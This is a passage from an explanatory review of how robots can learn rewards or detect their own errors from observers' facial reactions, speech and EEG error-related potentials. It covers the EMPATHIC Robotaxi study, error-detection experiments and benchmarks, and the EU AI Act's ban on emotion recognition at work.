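Cui and colleagues removed the button. They needed observers who cared about the result but weren't trying to teach, so they made the observers' pay depend on the agent's performance. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, received $12 in poker chips and spent $4 in each of three sessions to lease a "Robotaxi", a yellow bus on an eight-by-eight grid. The taxi earned them $6 for each passenger, and cost them $1 when it hit a roadblock and $5 when it hit a parked car. They chose their own vehicle; the choice affected only its appearance, but was meant to increase their emotional investment. All they knew about the cameras was that the researchers were recording their reactions "for research purposes".

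The researchers deliberately made the taxi drive badly. After each collision or pick-up, it chose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and at every step it had a 10 per cent chance of choosing again. This gave the observers plenty to react to, and the researchers knew the exact reward behind each reaction.

Before training a network, the six researchers tried to read the faces themselves. Each watched a shortened session from every observer, with coloured masks hiding what the objects were, and ranked the three kinds of object by reward. They scored the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation:

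τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and guessing averages 0. Three objects make three pairs, so a ranking with one pair in the wrong order scores 1/3. The researchers who designed the experiment averaged 0.209, or about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order. The best of them reached 0.569, or 78 per cent, and was the only one significantly above chance. One did worse than guessing. The faces evidently contain information about the reward, but most of the researchers couldn't extract much of it.

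Two of the researchers then marked every smile, pout, frown, nod, head shake, eye-roll and raised eyebrow in the videos, without seeing the game. Frowns tended to follow losses and nods tended to follow gains, most often by about a second and a half. Smiles were common but did not track losses or gains, much as with the coffee robot's customers. Losses of $1 and $5 produced very similar gestures, so a single gesture is a better indicator of whether something went wrong than of how badly.

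### From video to a probability

EMPATHIC's reaction mapping starts by running a program called OpenFace on 30 video frames a second. In each frame, OpenFace measures the position and angle of the head and the facial action units, which are coded movements of particular face muscles. Nods and shakes are rhythmic, so the system subtracts the head's average position and breaks the remaining movement into frequencies. It then merges neighbouring frames and keeps the highest value of each feature, so that a brief twitch isn't averaged away.

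The network takes 13 consecutive merged frames as input. Reactions in the videos clustered between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, but an automated search found that the best window covered only the time from the event onward. In live use, the system therefore has to wait for the window to fill before it can estimate the reward. The network outputs a probability for each of the three rewards, −5, −1 and +6. Cui and colleagues gave it no information about the taxi's position or actions, so that it could also interpret the reactions of someone watching a different machine.

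Training adjusts the network to make this loss as small as possible:

L = −log p(correct reward) − λ₁ · log p(correct sign) + λ₂ · ‖a − o‖

Here a stands for the gestures that the researchers marked by hand and o for the network's prediction of them. The automated search set λ₁ to 2 and λ₂ to 1. Suppose the taxi hits a parked car, and the network gives −5 a probability of 0.5, −1 a probability of 0.3 and +6 a probability of 0.2. The first term is then 0.69. The two negative rewards have a combined probability of 0.8, so the second term adds 0.45. If the probabilities of −1 and +6 were swapped, the first term would stay the same but the second would rise to 0.71. The loss is therefore smaller when the network confuses a crash with a bump than when it confuses a crash with a passenger. The gesture term helps the network learn from a small set of videos, though the mapping also did better than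 chance without it.

The agent uses these probabilities to work out which objects to seek. It can tell the three kinds apart, but it doesn't know which reward belongs to which. There are six possible assignments, and it starts by treating them as equally likely. After each event it multiplies its belief in every assignment m by the probability, given the observer's reaction x, of the reward that m predicts:

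P(m | event, x) ∝ P(reward predicted by m | x) · P(m)

Suppose the taxi runs into object A and the observer frowns, which produces the probabilities above. The taxi then runs into object B and the observer nods, and the network gives +6 a probability of 0.6 and each of the two losses 0.2.

| Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Belief after the frown at A | Belief after the nod at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
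| −5 | +6 | −1 | 25% | 42% |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 15% | 25% |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 25% | 14% |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 15% | 8% |
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 10% | 6% |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 10% | 6% |

After two reactions, the agent assigns a 67 per cent probability to B being the object to seek. A misread face would shift the agent's beliefs, but later reactions could correct the error. Correction is harder if the agent starts with a strong wrong belief. Of the starting beliefs that Cui and colleagues tried, the worst was 90 per cent confidence in the assignment that swaps the two losses, as one would expect if people's faces look similar after −1 and −5.

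### The taxi and the arm

Cui and colleagues first tested the mapping on one held-out session from each of the 17 observers. It ranked the objects significantly better than guessing (p = 0.0024), though they had trained it on the same observers' other sessions.

The live test used ten new observers. Because of the pandemic, they were friends of the researchers who watched from home, unpaid and without the practice round that the original observers had. During each session, the agent updated its beliefs about the rewards from the observer's face and changed its driving to match. It earned more than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions, and the difference was significant in eight. Seven sessions ended with the most belief on reward assignments that lead to optimal behaviour. Two of the six possible assignments do this, because they put passengers first, so guessing would succeed about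 a third of the time. This is the best evidence that a program can learn from the face of an observer it has never met, although it comes from a simple game and only one session per person.

Fourteen of the original observers watched a physical robot arm sort rubbish. They earned $2 for each can it put in the recycling bin and lost $1 for anything else. Each person saw seven of eight different attempts, all under 20 seconds long. The researchers had recorded the movements in advance by guiding the arm by hand.

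The arm receives 40 motor commands a second, but people react to larger events, such as the arm going for the wrong bottle. The mapping's window was too short to capture such events. Cui and colleagues therefore kept only its estimate of whether a reaction was positive or negative, and averaged this over the whole attempt and then over all the observers. Ranking the eight attempts by this average gave a correlation of 0.70 with their ranking by money earned (p = 0.034).

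The correlation is strong for a network trained on a cartoon taxi game, but the arm itself learned nothing. The network's training data already included all these observers' faces, and the score pooled reactions from up to 14 people, whereas a robot in a kitchen usually has only one or two observers. The result supports using faces to compare finished performances, but it provides little evidence about whether an arm could use them to improve.

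Cui and colleagues also tried to predict other quantities from the faces, including the advantage. The networks they trained for this all memorised their training data and did no better on new data than predicting the average. Faces may still reflect the advantage. Two moments a fraction of a second apart can have very different advantages while the face barely changes, so the networks were being trained to give different answers for nearly identical pictures.

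### Money, attention and timing

The original observers had money at stake and nothing else to look at, and neither condition is likely in a home. Unpaid friends also reacted usefully in the live test, though Cui and colleagues suspect that paying them would have improved the results. Attention and differences between people are bigger worries. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes*, Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016) had 11 people teach a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance. Participants averaged about 32 visible responses each, but one produced more than 77, and some paid less attention as the session went on. It was fairly easy to guess the most expressive person's verdict before they gave it, but very difficult to do so for the three who barely reacted, and no amount of training data from expressive people would change that.

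Timing may be the hardest part to carry over to physical work. In the taxi game, events are discrete and the agent knows when it has hit an object, so the reaction mapping only has to interpret the seconds that follow. An arm wiping a table has no such events, which makes credit assignment much harder. EMPATHIC's mapping also has no memory of the earlier interaction. *REACT* (2024), which provides two sets of recordings of people reacting to robots and rating them over time, offers preliminary evidence that this history makes a reaction easier to interpret.

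Physical robots have adapted to people's facial expressions in social tasks. Li and colleagues describe a robot tutor that spent two months in preschool classrooms with 34 children. Its reward combined how engaged and how happy the children looked, and it learned how to motivate each child through its choice of words and gestures. For physical tasks, the closest later work uses other signals, such as the brain responses that trained the simulated arm in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*.

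### Emotion recognition and the law

Even a robot that read faces well could be illegal in many of the places where robots work. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the main reason is the imbalance of power, which makes it hard for workers and students to refuse. The Act's preamble also cites the systems' weak scientific basis, including their limited reliability and poor generalisation. The ambiguous smiles in Cui and colleagues' study are consistent with that criticism.

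The ban has applied since February 2025. Authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the opening article of the same series, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment gives companies more time to meet the requirements for high-risk systems but does not suspend or defer the existing prohibitions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview, updated since the amendment, still lists emotion recognition at work and in education among the banned practices.

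Detecting a frown is legal, but the ban applies once a system uses the frown to infer an emotion, as Arakawa and colleagues' table does explicitly. EMPATHIC is a less obvious case because it converts muscle movements directly into a reward without naming an emotion. But the Act counts satisfaction as an emotion. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) also treats attitudes as equivalent to emotions, so that companies can't avoid the ban by changing the label. A system that estimated how pleased a warehouse worker was with a robot would therefore probably be illegal. The guidelines are not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

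The safety exception covers protecting life and health but not property, and the guidelines rule out using the data for any other purpose. A robot arm that stopped when a worker looked frightened might qualify, but its owner could not then use the same recordings to teach it to shelve items more neatly. The worker's consent is not an exception. Laboratory studies have more freedom because the guidelines list research and development among the exclusions from the Act.

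Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk, which brings further obligations. A café could let a robot read its customers' faces if it made sure the system didn't track the staff. A home robot would be legal on the same terms when only the family was watching. But the guidelines define a workplace as any space where someone works, so the ban might apply as soon as a cleaner or carer came in.

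Asking for consent also changes the signal. The observers in Cui and colleagues' study agreed to be recorded but learned the purpose only afterwards, which would hardly be acceptable for a product. People who know that a robot adapts to their faces can pull faces to steer it, and Cui and colleagues warn that this could be harmful if the robot also works around other people, for example in a hospital corridor. The museum visitors who believed that their faces counted were easier to read, but they were deliberately producing a signal that the method was supposed to get without any effort from them.

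## Do people's reactions reveal a robot's mistakes?

Detecting a robot's mistakes is a narrower aim than inferring a whole reward from an observer's face, and it should be easier. The faces of the Robotaxi's observers, for instance, indicated whether something had gone wrong more reliably than how badly. People react to almost every error they see a robot make, but they also react to many other things, and programs that use only their faces have often done little better than guessing. A system from Johns Hopkins University did well in the laboratory by stopping to ask when it detected a reaction.

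### From a detection to a pause or a penalty

When a program detects an error, the robot can pause to prevent further damage and let someone fix the problem. Alternatively, a learning algorithm can penalize what the robot just did, for example with a reward of −1, which makes the robot less likely to do it again.

False alarms matter in both cases, but differently. Suppose a detector raises the alarm after a share h of real errors and a share f of correct actions, and a particular action goes wrong with probability e. If every alarm costs the robot 1, the average reward for that action is

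−[h · e + f · (1 − e)] = −f − (h − f) · e

Suppose observers react to 80 per cent of drops (h = 0.8) and 10 per cent of successful grasps (f = 0.1), and each reaction gives the robot a reward of −1. If its gripper drops the mug in 10 per cent of rim grasps and 50 per cent of handle grasps, a rim grasp earns −0.17 on average and a handle grasp −0.45, so the robot learns to prefer the rim despite the false alarms. The difference between these averages is proportional to h − f, which is 0.7 here. If h − f were 0.01, the averages would differ by only 0.004, and the robot would need thousands of times as many grasps to tell them apart. The calculation also assumes that false alarms are equally common after every action. If people wince whenever the arm moves fast, the robot will learn to move it slowly, whether or not speed causes errors.

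If the robot pauses at every alarm, the main problem is the low base rate, the share of checks that follow an error. Suppose the same detector checks the observer's face every few seconds, and one check in 50 follows an error. Then 1.6 per cent of checks produce a correct alarm and 9.8 per cent a false one, so about six of every seven pauses are unnecessary. That may be tolerable if each pause is short.

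### A robot that stops and asks

The Johns Hopkins system keeps its pauses short. It uses a robot arm, a microphone and two cameras pointed at the person working with the arm (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025, *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*). OpenFace, the program that EMPATHIC also used, measures the person's facial action units. A model trained on recordings from an earlier experiment then classifies, moment by moment, whether the expression could be a response to an error. If it could be for more than half of the last four seconds, the system flags a possible error.

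Speech can also indicate a possible error. GPT-4, a language model, sorts what the person says into requests, answers, explicit error reports, reactions and irrelevant remarks. "You missed it" counts as a reaction because it hints at an error without clearly reporting one.

The system then keeps the flag only if the arm was moving at the time or had moved within the previous three seconds, so a laugh at a text message has no effect if the arm has been still for longer than that. If the system keeps the flag, the arm pauses and the robot asks a yes-or-no question, such as "Is everything going according to plan?" The question never mentions errors, because Stiber and colleagues didn't want to suggest that the robot was error-prone. If the person confirms a problem, the robot apologises and starts a pre-programmed recovery. If the person says all is well, the system becomes less sensitive to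 facial expressions for a while. People can also report an error directly at any time.

The four-second window makes the system respond more slowly than people's faces do. In the pasta-box experiment, expressions began to change after half a second, but this system counts a facial response only if it fills more than two seconds of the window, so it misses brief winces.

### What the question added

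Stiber and colleagues tested the system with 28 people. Half worked with the full system and half with a version that relied only on spoken error reports. In one task, participants built a small bench from pipes that they asked the arm to fetch. The arm was programmed to miss a pipe once and to fetch the wrong one once. In the other task, participants told the arm how to sort food and office supplies into two boxes. It put a jar of nuts in with the office supplies and later froze for seven seconds while holding some earbuds. The face model had been trained on data from a different assembly task, with none from packing.

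| | Assembly | Packing |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay, full system | 8.98 s | 4.78 s |
| Average delay, spoken reports only | 11.22 s | 6.74 s |
| Errors caught, full system | 100% | 100% |
| Errors caught, spoken reports only | 100% | 91.7% |
| Full system: errors caught through implicit cues | 38.5% | 53.8% |
| Full system: errors caught through the face alone | 23% | 46% |

The face model transferred well to packing, where it accounted for nearly half of the detections. But people's own reports would have caught almost all the errors anyway, and the full system's main advantage was detecting them about two seconds sooner, partly because people spoke up sooner. With the full system, participants reported errors after 9.77 seconds in assembly and 4.04 seconds in packing, compared with 11.22 and 6.74 seconds with the other version. Stiber and colleagues think a robot that asks questions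 encourages people to report problems promptly. Implicit cues were faster than spoken reports in assembly, at 7.70 seconds, but not in packing, where they took 5.44 seconds.

The 100 per cent figure covers only errors that participants said they had noticed, so an error that everyone overlooked doesn't count against the system. Stiber and colleagues also don't report how often the robot stopped when it had made no mistake. This did happen, and participants took it surprisingly well. One thought that the robot asked only when it was unsure of what it had done. But each participant spent only one session with the robot, and someone who worked beside it every day might be less patient.

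The best argument for reading people's reactions is that some people wouldn't report a robot's mistakes on their own. Until the robot asked, one participant had not planned to report an error, doubting that the robot could fix it. Another felt uncomfortable telling the robot that it had done something wrong.

### Reactions in a hallway

Customers of the coffee robot could wander off or look at their phones, which participants in the laboratory couldn't easily do. Stiber and colleagues recorded 39 interactions with 49 people; 13 of the interactions were with groups. The robot had to put a capsule in a coffee machine, place a cup under it, press the button and deliver the drink. It made 43 errors, some planned, such as leaving out the capsule, and some unplanned. People reacted to 42 of them (97.67 per cent), but the delay averaged 18.81 seconds, which makes credit assignment hard.

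If people react to nearly every error, then h, the share of errors that produce a signal, is high. But whether the signal is informative also depends on how often people produce it when nothing has gone wrong.

| Reaction | During errors (share of 43 errors) | Outside errors (share of 39 interactions) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
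| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |

The two columns have different denominators, so they don't give h and f directly. Interactions lasted more than five minutes on average, while the first reaction to an error lasted less than ten seconds, so there was far more time for smiles outside errors. People probably smiled more per minute during errors, but a robot still couldn't infer much from seeing a smile. Smiles accompanied 26 errors, and 24 interactions contained a smile at some other time. Even if each of those 24 interactions contained only one such smile, a smile was almost as likely to accompany correct work as an error.

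Grimaces are much better evidence of an error. They accompanied nine errors, and nobody grimaced at any other time. But a robot that relied on them would have missed four out of five errors. Nine is also a small number, and the coders knew when the errors had happened, which may have affected how they classified ambiguous expressions.

People often helped the robot by hand during errors and never at other times. This is expected because people seldom help a robot that is managing by itself. Such help may also be easier to detect than a grimace. The coffee robot already had a camera that recognised hands in its workspace, but used it only to stop the arm for safety.

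Groups gave the robot more information about its errors than people on their own did, but also more irrelevant talk. Every group member reacted to errors in some way, which was not true of people on their own. Groups also volunteered details, such as the cause, about 22 of the 23 errors they saw, while people on their own did so for three of 20. One customer suggested that the machine hadn't pressed hard enough to puncture the capsule, which is far more useful to an engineer than a facial expression alone. But groups said about two informative sentences for every three unrelated to the robot, whereas the few remarks from people on their own were informative twice as often as they were irrelevant. Stiber and colleagues suggest giving more weight to reactions that several people share. This would work best if the system could distinguish reactions to the robot from reactions to a friend's laugh.

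Turning these reactions into penalties could also punish the wrong action, because people react to an error's consequences as well as to the error itself. The robot failed to recover promptly from 22 errors, and for 14 of these, people reacted again as the consequences unfolded, usually more explicitly than before. In one interaction, the robot dropped a capsule, made the motions of inserting it anyway, and brewed a cup of hot water. If the robot penalised its most recent action, the strongest penalty would fall on pressing the brew button, which would have been correct if the capsule had been in the machine.

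Some customers also reacted when the robot took two cups at a time, which they mistook for an error. The robot was designed to do this so that a full cup wouldn't be too hot to hold. An engineer might respond by explaining the second cup, but an algorithm that learned only from the reactions would teach the robot to stop using it.

### Detecting failure from the face alone

Since 2024, a series of competitions called ERR@HRI has used shared recordings to test how well programs can detect a robot's mistakes from people's faces, without speech or any knowledge of what the robot is doing. The first two editions gave teams ready-made measurements, such as facial movements and features of the voice. For the third, described in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) released the raw webcam video.

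The main track used the Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) dataset, in which 45 people watched 46 short videos at home. Forty of the videos showed a robot or a person failing at something, and the other six were controls that showed no failure. A program had to determine from the viewer's face alone whether the video showed a failure. The test set contained 326 recordings of nine people who were not in the training data, with 283 recordings made during failure videos and 43 during controls.

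This imbalance makes accuracy misleading. A program that always answered "failure" would be right 86.8 per cent of the time without looking at a single face. The competition therefore ranked teams by macro F1. For each class, F1 combines precision, the share of the program's answers for that class that are correct, with recall, the share of that class that it finds:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

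Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so the 43 control recordings count as much as the 283 failures. Always answering "failure" gives an F1 of 0.929 for failures and 0 for controls, which average to a macro F1 of about 0.465.

The organisers' baseline, a neural network trained directly on the video, scored 0.502. Its F1 was 0.892 for failures and 0.113 for controls, and its balanced accuracy (the average recall of the two classes) was 0.504. These scores imply that it recognised four of the 43 control recordings and mistook 24 of the 283 failures for controls. Someone who labelled 28 recordings as controls at random would also get about four right. If a robot were penalised whenever the network detected a failure, it would be penalised for 91.5 per cent of failures and 90.7 per cent of controls. That difference of 0.8 percentage points would be useless for training.

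Nine teams signed up and three submitted valid models. Parreira and colleagues report that all three beat a baseline in at least one track, but they don't give the teams' scores, so it is unclear whether any of them did much better than chance.

The task is difficult partly because each label applies to a whole recording, about 15 seconds long on average, and the viewer's face can't reveal a failure that hasn't happened yet. The baseline network classified one-second stretches and took a majority vote, so ten seconds of calm watching could easily outvote a short, clear reaction near the end. During failure videos, its first correct answer came 8.8 per cent of the way through on average, or after little more than a second. Most of the failures probably hadn't happened by then, which suggests that the network was predicting "failure" by default.

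The second track was about predicting an error from people's faces before it happens, which would be even more useful because a robot could stop in time. In the Bad Idea dataset, 29 people watched 30 videos that ended just before the outcome and predicted whether things would go well or badly. The program had to infer each person's prediction from about two seconds of video of their face. The baseline reached an AUC of 0.564, which is the probability that the program scores a randomly chosen "badly" recording higher than a randomly chosen "well" one. Guessing would give 0.5. Even a program with a perfect score would only have detected what viewers expected, and they could be wrong about the outcome.

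### A camera under the chin

Better measurements of the face help somewhat. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) had participants wear a neckband with two infrared cameras pointing up at the chin and cheeks. The band moves with its wearer, unlike a camera on a desk. Participants first spent about five minutes copying expressions and head movements in front of a phone that recorded the shape of their faces. A neural network learned from these recordings to convert the view from below into 52 facial movements and three head angles.

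Thirty people then watched 30 videos, ten of robots failing, ten of people failing and ten with no failure. Parreira and colleagues excluded five participants, two of them because their large earrings disturbed the images, and trained programs to detect reactions to failure in the rest. They used only footage from after the moment of failure as examples of a reaction, which avoids the labelling problem in BAD.

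| Input to the program | Accuracy on new people | Accuracy after training on 5% of the same person's data |
|---|---|---|
| Neck cameras, converted to facial movements | 65.8% | 84.7% |
| Front camera, measured with OpenFace | 60.6% | 78.8% |
| Neck cameras, raw images | 53.0% | not tested |
| Front camera, raw images | 51.5% | not tested |

About 58 per cent of the frames were neutral, so always answering "neutral" would have beaten both programs that worked from raw images. Their poor results help to explain the ERR@HRI baseline. With a few dozen people to learn from, a network that starts from pixels has to learn to recognise faces before it can learn to recognise reactions. The programs that started from facial movements did better, but even the best beat always answering "neutral" by only eight points. It also had an advantage, because the neck cameras' conversion network had already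 been calibrated to every participant's face.

The higher figure of 84.7 per cent may come partly from training on the individual, which makes sense because people differ in how they react. But the program may also have partly learned how someone sat and looked during a particular video. Parreira and colleagues picked the 5 per cent at random from the whole session, around 180 frames a person or six for each video, so the training frames probably included moments from nearly every video used in the test. A fairer test would train on some videos and test on others, because a robot would have to recognise a person's reaction to a mistake it had never made before.

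### When success is the surprise

All these programs rely on people reacting differently to errors and successes, and that depends on what people expect. In *RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026), 41 people, 12 of them healthcare professionals, fetched items from a robotic crash cart, a hospital trolley for emergency drugs and equipment. The cart told them which drawer to open and lit up that drawer. Participants believed the cart worked by itself, but an operator beside it controlled everything it said and did.

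Most participants made five requests, only one of which went smoothly. In the other four, in random order, the cart told participants to open "the drawer" without specifying which, replied three seconds late, pointed to the wrong drawer, or said it hadn't understood. Participants later named their main emotion for each request.

Batra and colleagues analysed 153 failures and 36 successes. Failures mostly led to confusion (31 per cent), annoyance (26 per cent) and frustration (about 20 per cent). As failures accumulated, frustration became more common relative to confusion. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (Liu, Parreira and Ju, 2025) also describes this escalation. Successes most often led to surprise (31 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of failures), because people did not expect the cart to work after several failures. Relief was the next most common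 reaction to success. Of the 19 reports of surprise, 11 followed a success, so a robot that treated surprise as a sign of error would have been wrong more often than right.

The same pattern appeared in the hallway on a smaller scale. Three of the seven people who returned to the coffee robot reacted when it got something right after getting it wrong before. One leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up. To interpret such a reaction, a detector would need the recent records of both the robot and the person.

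Pioldi, Batra and colleagues (2026) gave a detector that kind of memory in *REPAIR-Bench*. They used 184 of the crash-cart recordings and only visual information (facial action units and head position). The detector classified three-second windows as coming before or after the end of the cart's failed reply. Its macro F1 was 0.68 without memory and 0.80 when it carried over information from the person's earlier requests. The second score corresponds to a gap between h and f of about 0.6. The version with memory detected all 30 failures in the test set, with a median timing error of 2.97 seconds.

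This is by far the best result from faces alone among these tests on people the program had never seen, but the experiment's design may have inflated it. The design gave the program two possible clues that it would not get from a crash cart that failed once in a hundred requests. First, four of the five requests failed, so a program that had recorded four failures could predict that the next request would succeed, whatever the face looked like. Second, the "after" windows always come late in a request, when people have heard the reply and may be turning to the drawers, so a program could learn to recognise that stage of the task instead of a reaction to failure.

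Pioldi and colleagues also tried to identify the type of failure, which a robot needs to know to recover. For example, repeating the drawer number helps someone who didn't hear it, but not someone whom the cart sent to the wrong drawer. A face may show that someone is annoyed, but it rarely shows why, and the macro F1 for this task was 0.44. The program recognised successes very well, with an F1 of 0.93, but scored no higher than 0.40 on any of the four types of failure.

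### Why asking works better than watching

The Johns Hopkins system detected every error that its users noticed, while the ERR@HRI baseline did barely better than chance. This difference is partly due to scoring. A program that labels everything a failure would also detect every failure in the BAD test, but it would raise false alarms too. ERR@HRI penalises false alarms, whereas the Johns Hopkins study does not report their rate.

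The laboratory system also had much more information than the webcam programs, which had to classify faces without sound or any information about what the person was looking at. People's outright reports produced 61.5 per cent of the laboratory system's detections in assembly and 46.2 per cent in packing. The system also had audio of people's reactions, and Pioldi and colleagues call speech the most informative signal, though they deliberately left it out. Data on when the arm was moving let the system discard reactions that couldn't have been about the robot's work.

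The participants were also in different situations. A wrong pipe gets in the way of someone who is building a bench and has just asked for the right one, but someone at home watching a stranger's robot fall over on a screen has no reason to mind and may enjoy it. Parreira and colleagues suspect that online viewers are also more easily distracted than people in a laboratory.

Above all, asking the observer a question makes weak evidence usable. In the earlier example, the detector's alarms are right about 14 per cent of the time. If people answer the robot's question correctly 95 per cent of the time, a reply that something is wrong raises the probability of an error from 14 to about 76 per cent. The reply is deliberate evaluative feedback, and the robot uses the observer's face only to decide when to ask for it. The observer therefore has to answer, but doesn't have to watch for the right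 moment to give feedback.

A confirmed error would also be a better basis for a penalty than a frown, but the robot would still have to work out which action to penalise. In assembly, detection came nine seconds after the error on average, or about 150 control steps at the cube arm's rate. People's answers can help identify the action, because they often said more than yes or no. One participant explained that an item should have gone in the food box, not the office box, which identifies both the faulty action and the correct one. Stiber and colleagues recommend that future robots learn from such remarks. Their own robot used the answers only to decide whether to start a recovery and how sensitive to be to the next expression.

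## Can the brain activity of an observer train a robot?

People's brain responses have trained physical robot arms, but only to choose among three or four ready-made movements. When arms learned harder tasks, such as picking up an object among obstacles, the arms were simulated and the brain signals came from old recordings. A brain response takes the observer no effort and begins within half a second. But a computer typically misreads about a quarter of the responses, and the response may indicate surprise as much as disapproval.

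### The error-related potential

An electroencephalogram, or EEG, records voltages on the scalp, most of which have nothing to do with the robot. To isolate the error-related potential, researchers line up many recordings at the moment the robot starts to move. They average the recordings of wrong moves and right moves separately, then subtract one average from the other. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2015), the difference had a positive peak after about 300 milliseconds and a negative one after about 500, over the front and middle of the head.

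A similar response occurs when people make a mistake themselves, watch someone else make one, or see a machine disobey a command, for example when they steer a simulated car. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, compared published waveforms of this response and found different peaks and delays even for very similar tasks. Researchers therefore usually train a separate program for each person, called a decoder, to classify a single response as following a right or a wrong action.

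Training a decoder requires responses to actions that the researchers know to be right or wrong. Iturrate and colleagues told 12 volunteers where a device was supposed to go, then had each of them watch about 350 moves, 20 per cent of which went the wrong way. That gave the decoder only about 70 examples of errors per volunteer. More frequent errors would provide more examples but may weaken the response. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues cite an experiment in which the peaks were weaker with 40 per cent errors than with 20.

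For each move, the computer took the signals of eight electrodes from 200 to 800 milliseconds after the movement began, which came to 312 numbers. It transformed these into uncorrelated features, kept the roughly 36 that best separated right moves from wrong ones, and fitted a weighted sum of those features, with a cut-off to tell the two apart. Training took 25 minutes on average.

Eye movements also produce voltages on the scalp, so a decoder could rely on them instead of brain activity. If most wrong moves went left, for example, it could learn to detect glances to the left. Iturrate and colleagues therefore included errors in every direction and tested whether their decoders could tell one direction from another. The decoders did no better than chance.

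### Reaching a target that only the observer knew

The volunteers used their decoders to teach three devices. One was a cursor that moved along a row of nine positions. The others were a simulated arm and a physical arm, each of which could point at 13 positions. The physical arm's positions were 15 centimetres apart on a transparent panel. Only the volunteer knew which position was the target. Every few seconds the arm moved one position up, down, left or right. The reward was −1 if the decoder detected an error and +1 otherwise.

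The device learned by Q-learning, which adjusts the action value Q(s, a) after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new position, and the maximum is over the moves available there. Iturrate and colleagues set the learning rate α to 0.1 and the discount factor γ to 0.4. If all values start at 0 and the arm moves towards the target without triggering an alarm, the value of that move rises to 0.1. If the decoder raises a false alarm the next time the arm makes that move, and the values at the new position are still 0, the value falls to −0.01, so one false alarm cancels one correct reading. With γ at 0.4, a reward two moves later is weighted by only 0.16, so the observer's response to the current move matters most, much as in TAMER.

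The decoders were right 74.3 per cent of the time for the physical arm, and about as often for the other devices. In 100 moves, the physical arm reached its target 12.75 times on average, starting from a new position each time, compared with about 2.3 times for an arm that moved at random. It reached targets that had not appeared in the decoder's training almost as often, 12.54 times on average. This is good evidence that the decoders had learned to detect people's judgements rather than particular movements.

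Even late in a run, the arm still needed about twice as many moves as the shortest route to a practice target. This may be partly because it kept choosing moves at random at least 20 per cent of the time. The task was also very small. With 13 positions and four directions, it had at most 52 combinations of position and move, so 100 moves were enough to try each about twice. An arm that moves continuously rarely repeats exactly the same movement from the same position, and Iturrate and colleagues leave open how their method would scale to more complex tasks.

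### Learning what a gesture means

In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017), a person made one of three hand gestures, and a robot arm had to learn whether the person wanted it to go left, right or forward. A sensor measured the direction of the palm and how far the hand was closed, but nobody programmed the meaning of the gestures. After the arm chose a move, a decoder checked the person's brain response for signs of an error. The reward was 0 if the decoder detected an error and 1 if it did not. Seven people worked with a simulated arm and seven with a physical one.

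The decoders were trained on responses from people who only watched, which was quicker than having them gesture. Each person saw 360 moves, of which 40 (11 per cent) were wrong. A move of the physical arm lasts up to two seconds, so it is hard to predict exactly when someone will notice an error. The decoder examined two overlapping stretches of EEG after every move, and the arm received its reward only if neither contained an error response. This causes more false alarms but fewer misses. A miss is worse because it rewards the arm for a wrong move, while a false alarm only withholds a reward.

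With the physical arm, the decoders' balanced accuracy was 90 per cent, and the arm chose the wrong move about five times in 60, compared with about 40 if it had guessed. But Kim and colleagues had first given the arm three examples of each gesture, made by someone else, with perfect feedback. The accuracy figure is also based on very few errors, since the arm made only 34 across all seven people. The reported rates imply that the decoders caught 28 of them. For the two people with whom the arm made the most mistakes, the decoders caught only three of six and four of seven.

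The brain signal's contribution is clearer in a follow-up with four gestures, *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020). The arm chose wrongly 12.6 per cent of the time with prior knowledge and 31.8 per cent without it. Guessing among four moves would be wrong 75 per cent of the time, so the arm learned a good deal from the brain responses. The decoders missed 29 per cent of errors in the first condition and 37 per cent in the second, and raised false alarms after 11 and 14 per cent of correct moves.

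The sensor also misread about 6 per cent of the gestures. When this happened, people judged the arm by the gesture they had made, but the arm applied that judgement to the gesture the sensor had recorded. Even a correctly decoded brain response could therefore teach the arm the wrong meaning for a gesture, just as Nexi learned the wrong lesson when its cameras lost the object.

### What decoder errors do to the reward

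As with faces, how well a robot can learn from a decoder's alarms depends on h − f, where h is the share of wrong actions that trigger an alarm and f is the share of right actions that do. If the robot receives a reward of −1 for an alarm and +1 otherwise, as in Iturrate and colleagues' experiment, the average reward is 1 − 2f for a right action and 1 − 2h for a wrong one, a difference of 2(h − f).

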